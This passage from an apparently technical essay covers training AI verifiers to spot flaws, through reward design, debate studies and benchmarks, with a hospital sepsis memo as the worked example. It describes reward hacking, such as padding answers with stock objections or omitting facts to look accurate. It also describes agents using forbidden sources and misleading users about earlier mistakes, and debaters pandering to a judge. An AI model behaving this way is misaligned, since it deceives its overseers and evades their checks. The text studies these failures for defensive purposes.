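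The results for AI judges are mixed. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer a possible explanation for such differences. They had one model propose an answer to a coding or logic problem and another agree or disagree with it, while a weaker model judged. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's objection without testing it.

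Almost all of the benefit in that experiment came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. If the same holds for disputed flaws, one short argument that the flaw is real and one that it isn't might be enough, which would take much less effort than a full debate.

These studies measured accuracy on questions with known answers, but a disputed flaw may not have a known answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, held debates on 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, so nobody could compute the judge's accuracy. When the debaters took turns, the judge favored whoever spoke second. When given a description of the judge, models also preferred to argue for the side the judge seemed likely to favor, even when it went against the view they had given earlier.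 It therefore seems wise to have both sides write at the same time and to tell them nothing about the judge.

For the sepsis memo, a debate might reveal that coding staff see the alert, or that the reviewing doctors do too. But debate is a poor way to decide whether the memo should serve the medical director or the finance director, because the standard would then depend on which model was more persuasive.

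## Training a verifier on these flaws and testing it on natural errors

Once the builders have agreed which planted flaws are real, they can train a verifier on them by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training favors the ones that score well. They have to choose the scoring rule carefully, because training also favors high-scoring answers they never meant to reward.

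A new flaw in the sepsis memo can serve as a test case. Suppose the clean memo says that the nurses who now screen patients at Hospital A will answer the alerts instead, so the change saves no nursing time. The perturber keeps this plan on page two but lists the nurses' screening hours as a saving in the budget on page five. Each passage looks reasonable on its own, because the nurses will stop screening and someone has to answer the alerts. But if the managers cut those hours, nobody will be free to respond to an alert. A staffing plan in the appendix shows that both passages refer to the same nurses.

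### Rewarding the verifier

The verifier returns a list of objections, or reports that it found none. A grader who has the answer key looks for an objection that matches the planted flaw. An independent checker, who has the hospitals' records but not the key, judges the rest. With invented weights, the reward could be

R_V = M + 0.25U − 0.1N − 0.5F

M is 1 if an objection describes both the planted flaw and its consequence, 0.5 if only the flaw, and 0 otherwise. U is 1 if the verifier reports a real and consequential flaw that nobody planted, and 0 otherwise. N counts true remarks that would not affect the reader's decision, and F counts false objections.

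| Verifier's answer | M | U | N | F | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The budget saves the hours of the same nurses who must answer the alerts. If managers cut them, nobody will respond." | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "The same nurses appear in the alert plan and in the savings. The memo also has no plan for when the computers are down." | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| "The savings look optimistic. The percentages need a decimal place. The alert and the nurses screened different patients." | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | −0.7 |

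The last answer is right that the savings are too high, but it gives no reason, so it doesn't match the key. The claim about different patients is false, since the memo says both methods screened the same patients.

With these weights, an objection that has a probability p of matching the key in full, and is otherwise false, scores p − 0.5(1 − p) on average, so it is worth making if p is above one third. Builders who expect busy readers to act on every objection might want a heavier penalty for false ones.

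#### Matching an answer to the key

Recchia and colleagues found that rewarding the verifier for a correct verdict alone, though easier, measures something different from whether it can name the actual error. On some of their datasets, models that were about equally good at telling flawed solutions from correct ones differed much more in how often they named the error.

Explanations are harder to match reliably. On their set of difficult medical questions, a single clinician's description of the error matched the key only 34% of the time. The researchers also showed a model the sound and flawed solutions to 191 graduate-level science questions side by side, and its choice of first error matched the key on 74% of them. Some of these mismatches may have been reasonable answers that the key didn't cover or the grader didn't recognize. Before treating a mismatch as a failure, builders should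 measure how often an expert who has seen both versions matches the key.

#### Real flaws that nobody planted

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents SPOT, a benchmark of errors in published papers. Its scoring counts every reported error that isn't on the benchmark's list as a false positive. Son, Hong and colleagues defend this with case studies of two papers, in which experts found only one genuine error that the list had missed, a wrong unit. This rule may be acceptable for a benchmark, but training with it would teach the verifier to leave real flaws unreported.

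Giving such objections a score of zero has a similar effect. If an objection can never receive credit and the checker might wrongly reject it, the verifier does better to leave it out. The small credit U is meant to prevent this. U should stay below the credit for the planted flaw because it relies on the checker's judgment without an answer key.

Checking the clean version is a quick test, because the perturber can't have planted a flaw that appears there too. The missing plan for computer failures is one such flaw. Once the checker has confirmed a flaw of this kind, the builders should repair both versions or drop the pair.

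### Rewarding the perturber

The perturber should earn credit only for a flaw that is valid, consequential and missed:

R_P = v × h × (1 − M) / k

Here v is 1 if the flaw is real and the verifier has the evidence needed to find it, and h is 1 if the flaw changes the reader's decision or the result of the work. Each is otherwise 0. M comes from the verifier's answer, ideally averaged over several attempts, and k is the number of flaws in the current batch that use the same trick. If v, h and k are all 1, the three answers in the table earn the perturber 0, 0.5 and 1.

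### What happens if a term is missing

Without the penalty F, the verifier could attach twelve stock objections to every memo and get full marks whenever one was correct. With the penalty, eleven false objections lose 5.5 points, so this answer scores −4.5 on a flawed memo where one objection is correct and −6 on a sound memo. The training set still has to include sound memos, because otherwise the verifier would never be penalized for assuming that every text has a flaw.

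Dropping N makes true but trivial remarks free. A verifier might then bury its one important objection under comments about decimal places.

Without v in its reward, the perturber could be rewarded for changes that aren't valid flaws. It could add a true and relevant fact, such as a sharp rise in the alert's price, that gives the managers a good reason to change their decision. The verifier would correctly flag nothing, and the perturber would get a reward of 1. It could also get 1 by planting the false saving and deleting everything that shows who will answer the alerts, which would leave a flaw that nobody could find. Training on either kind of example would teach the verifier to guess. Without h, the perturber could overstate the saving by a few minutes a week, and the verifier would learn to flag trivial errors.

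The term k is included because a model that finds one successful trick tends to repeat it. *Hide and Seek with LLMs* (Zou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of training a small model to write wrong solutions to mathematics problems. Against a model that rates answers, 94.6% of the small model's solutions contained an obvious mistake or a hint that something was wrong. With no opponent, 31.9% ended with a different answer after correct reasoning. Against a model that had to diagnose the error and trained alongside it, 92.6% had neither fault. An opponent that keeps learning may therefore reduce repetition, as k is meant to, but researchers should still count how many different tricks the model uses.

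### Four training experiments

#### Helpful and sneaky provers

In the mathematics game described earlier, from *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), the same model writes both the correct solutions, in a "helpful" role, and the sneaky ones. A program checks whether a planted flaw is real by comparing the solution's final answer with the known one. The verifier gives each solution a score but no explanation.

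The reward that worked best for the solution writer starts by subtracting the average verifier score for a batch of solutions, leaving V′:

- If V′ is above zero, the reward is V′ when the solution suits the role (correct for helpful, wrong for sneaky) and −V′ when it doesn't.
- Otherwise the reward is −1.

When the sneaky role writes a solution that scores 0.8 above average, its reward is therefore 0.8 if the solution is wrong and −0.8 if it is correct. An unconvincing solution gets −1 either way.

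The researchers also tried a stricter rule, which worked less well. It gave the verifier's score as the reward for any solution that suited the role, and −2 for any that didn't. The sneaky role learned quickly to be wrong but only slowly to be convincing, and the researchers suspect that the two roles settled into different styles. They may not have found the best settings for this rule, but R_P is similar in that a flaw that fails one check gets no reward. Builders who use R_P should therefore watch for the same pattern, and could give the perturber some partial credit early in training.

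Each round trained a new verifier on solutions from the original model and all earlier rounds, which should help keep later verifiers from missing old tricks. Training went well when the verifier used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the solution writer's computing power. It became unstable at a ten-thousandth, and when the two models were the same size, the verifier did not become more robust from round to round.

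The flaws in this experiment were local and became more so as training went on.

#### Hide and Seek

Zou and colleagues reward explanations without matching them to a key. Their diagnoser compares a solution with the reference answer and writes a report on what is wrong. A third model, which doesn't train, then tries to correct the solution using the report. Most of the rewards have the form

reward = max(main, 0.05) × (0.6 + 0.4 × secondary)

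The main part of the diagnoser's reward is essentially whether it judged the solution correctly, and the secondary part is whether the correction succeeded. A correct verdict in a report of the right format and length earns 0.6 if the correction fails and 1 if it succeeds. The error writer earns reward mainly for being wrong and secondarily for defeating the diagnosis and the correction. By the same formula, it earns about 0.61 for an error that the others find and fix, and about 0.99 for one that they don't.

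The researchers tested five models on solutions from the trained error writer. The models corrected 36% to 53% of these solutions when they used their own diagnoses, and 66% to 70% when they used the trained diagnoser's.

The improvement is large, but the diagnoser has the reference answer, so the result doesn't show that it can find errors unaided. The diagnoser may also help the correcting model simply by passing that answer on. A verifier for the sepsis memo would have no reference answer. The flaws were mistakes in mathematical solutions, so they were presumably local, and they came from the same error writer that the diagnoser had trained against.

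#### A critic and an outside validator

*RLAC* (2025) uses a generator's own mistakes instead of planted flaws. The generator tries to write a correct short biography or program, and a critic names one thing that is probably wrong with it, such as a date or an input that the program can't handle. An outside validator checks that one point by using Wikipedia or running the code. If the validator confirms the error, the critic earns 1 and the generator 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed.

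This saves work because a text is fully correct only if its weakest point is correct, so if a good critic finds that point, nothing else needs to be checked. For eight-sentence biographies by an 8-billion-parameter model, training raised the share of correct facts from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% with 5.7 times as many checks.

Both the validator and the critic's continued training mattered. When the researchers replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones, training slightly lowered a smaller model's accuracy, from 61.9% to 60.7%. In a programming experiment, the share of a frozen critic's test cases that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, as the generator learned what the critic tended to look for. The share stayed above 39% for a critic that kept training.

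The biographies also show how training against local errors can encourage omissions. With a frozen critic, the smaller model reached 82.5% accuracy, slightly above the 81.7% it reached with a trained critic. But it stated only 17.8 correct facts per biography, compared with 21.6 with the trained critic and 19.6 before training. Its accuracy rose partly because it said less, and a critic that checks only what a text states cannot flag what is missing.

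These errors were natural but local, because each was a single fact or test case. No reference like Wikipedia exists for checking whether a memo is slanted. Builders who planted the slant themselves can use their answer key instead of a validator.

#### Checking a monitor's claims about an agent

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent together with a monitor that reads the agent's whole run. The monitor either accuses the agent of a deception or reports that it found none. A fixed model checks the claim and gives the monitor +c for a correct accusation, 0 for correctly reporting none, and −c for anything else, including a missed deception. The agent loses reward when the fixed model confirms an accusation.

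Penalizing misses makes the monitor more likely to accuse. If a possible accusation is right with probability p, and the run is honest otherwise, the expected reward is (2p − 1)c for accusing and −pc for staying silent. The monitor should therefore accuse whenever p is above one third. Without this penalty, the threshold would be one half.

The training can tolerate some mistakes by the checker. The three scores are c apart, so an average error of less than c/2 on each claim can't make a worse answer outscore a better one. Confusing a correct accusation with an invalid one shifts the score by 2c, so in practice the checker must make that mistake on fewer than a quarter of claims.

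Li and colleagues require each accusation to quote the deceptive behavior and the evidence for it, and to explain how they are connected. The model judges the explanation only after a program confirms that both quotations appear in the run. Adding the program reduced the share of invalid claims the model approved from 50.6% to 1.9%. The agent also stopped using a forbidden source of answers, which it had continued to use on almost every question without the program.

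A grader for planted flaws could use the same check to keep F accurate, but a verifier can't quote what a memo leaves out. For an omission, the verifier could instead quote the missing fact from the records, and the grader could search the memo for it.

Consulting a forbidden source is a local fault, because it is visible in one line of the log. Another of their tests involves a fault that is closer to non-local. A user asks an agent about a mistake it made or a hidden aim it followed earlier in the run, and the monitor has to compare the reply with what happened before to tell whether it is misleading. Training reduced deceptive replies from 69.0% to 7.2% for the largest model tested. Here too, nobody had planted a fault in a sound run. The researchers also measured how the agent behaved in the environments where it had trained, so the result is weak evidence of how well the monitor would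 do on other agents' work.

### Holding out one kind of flaw

None of these four experiments trained a verifier on planted omissions, inferior designs or slants and then tested it on natural ones. Training on planted bugs did help CriticGPT find natural bugs, but most of those were probably local. Li, Wu and colleagues trained a model to detect misleading news previews, most of which left out background or conditions. The previews were natural in both training and testing, so the model's success doesn't show that planted flaws would work as training data.

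Builders can run a preliminary test without any natural errors by leaving one kind of flaw out of the training set. For example, they could train one verifier on omissions, inferior designs and faults in agents' runs, train another on those three kinds plus slants, and test both on slants. They should train both on the same number of examples and set their thresholds so that both have the same false alarm rate. No test memo should share a clean twin with a training memo.

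Suppose that, at a false alarm rate of 5%, the untrained model catches 20% of slants, the verifier that never saw a slant catches 32%, and the one that trained on slants catches 60%. The share of the improvement that carries over is then

(32 − 20) / (60 − 20) = 30%

The builders can repeat this for each kind of flaw. A low share would suggest that they need to plant every kind they care about, and that the verifier will probably miss kinds nobody has thought of. A high share is encouraging but not conclusive, because the same perturber may have produced all the flaws and left similar patterns in them.

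### Testing on natural errors

*FindTheFlaws*, a collection by Recchia and colleagues, seems suited to this test because experts annotated its errors, but only some of those errors are natural. In three of its five datasets, covering mathematics, science and programming, models planted the errors on request, and people revised many of them. The medical dataset contains errors that GPT-4 made on its own while answering exam questions. Without the questions on which the clinicians' answers were too unreliable, it has 160 flawed answers and 62 sound ones, so a test on it can measure both detection and false alarms.

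The remaining dataset, CELS, has 452 arguments that models wrote about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. The models were told to defend both answers to each question, so about half the arguments support a wrong answer. Experts marked sentences that seemed illogical, untrue, or "true but misleading". The last group is the most useful here, but the final labels merge all three into "flawed", so builders would have to use the experts' comments to identify the misleading sentences. Sentence-by-sentence labels also can't record omissions.

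SPOT's errors are more clearly natural. Son and colleagues collected 91 errors from 83 papers, and the papers' authors had acknowledged every error. Of these, 59 led to corrections and 32 to retractions.

| Kind of error in SPOT | Number |
|---|---|
| Equation or proof | 37 |
| Duplicated figure | 27 |
| Inconsistent data | 18 |
| Statistical reporting | 4 |
| Wrong or mislabeled material | 3 |
| Experiment setup, such as a missing control | 2 |

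Only the last row clearly concerns experimental design, and it contains just two errors, so a verifier can only score 0%, 50% or 100% on it. The shortage is partly because the researchers kept a complaint only if it pointed to a specific section, figure, equation or table, which would exclude many non-local flaws. A verifier also has to name the right location to get credit. SPOT can therefore show whether training on non-local flaws has damaged a verifier's ability to find ordinary errors, but not whether the verifier has learned to find non-local ones.

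OpenAI's o3 was the best of the models that Son and colleagues tested on SPOT in spring 2025. It found 21.1% of the errors in the benchmark, and 6.1% of the errors it reported matched one of them. Those models are now several generations old, so anyone using SPOT should run the current model, before training it on planted flaws, as a baseline instead of relying on the published scores.

A better test would use natural flaws of the kinds that the verifier trained on. For omissions, builders could use the notes from commercial scribes in which a panel confirmed that a fact was missing. For designs, they could collect corrections and retractions issued because of flawed methods, including those that don't trace the flaw to one location. By the approximation used earlier for readers, it would take about 80 flaws of each kind to distinguish a verifier that detects 40% of them from one that detects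 20%, or somewhat fewer if both verifiers read the same texts.

The natural test set also needs sound texts, but it is hard to be sure that a real document is sound. One solution is to collect the objections from the trained and untrained verifiers that don't match a known flaw, and have experts judge a random sample without knowing which verifier made each one. If the trained verifier finds more of the known flaws and the experts uphold at least as large a share of its other objections, it has probably become better at finding natural flaws and is not just raising more objections.
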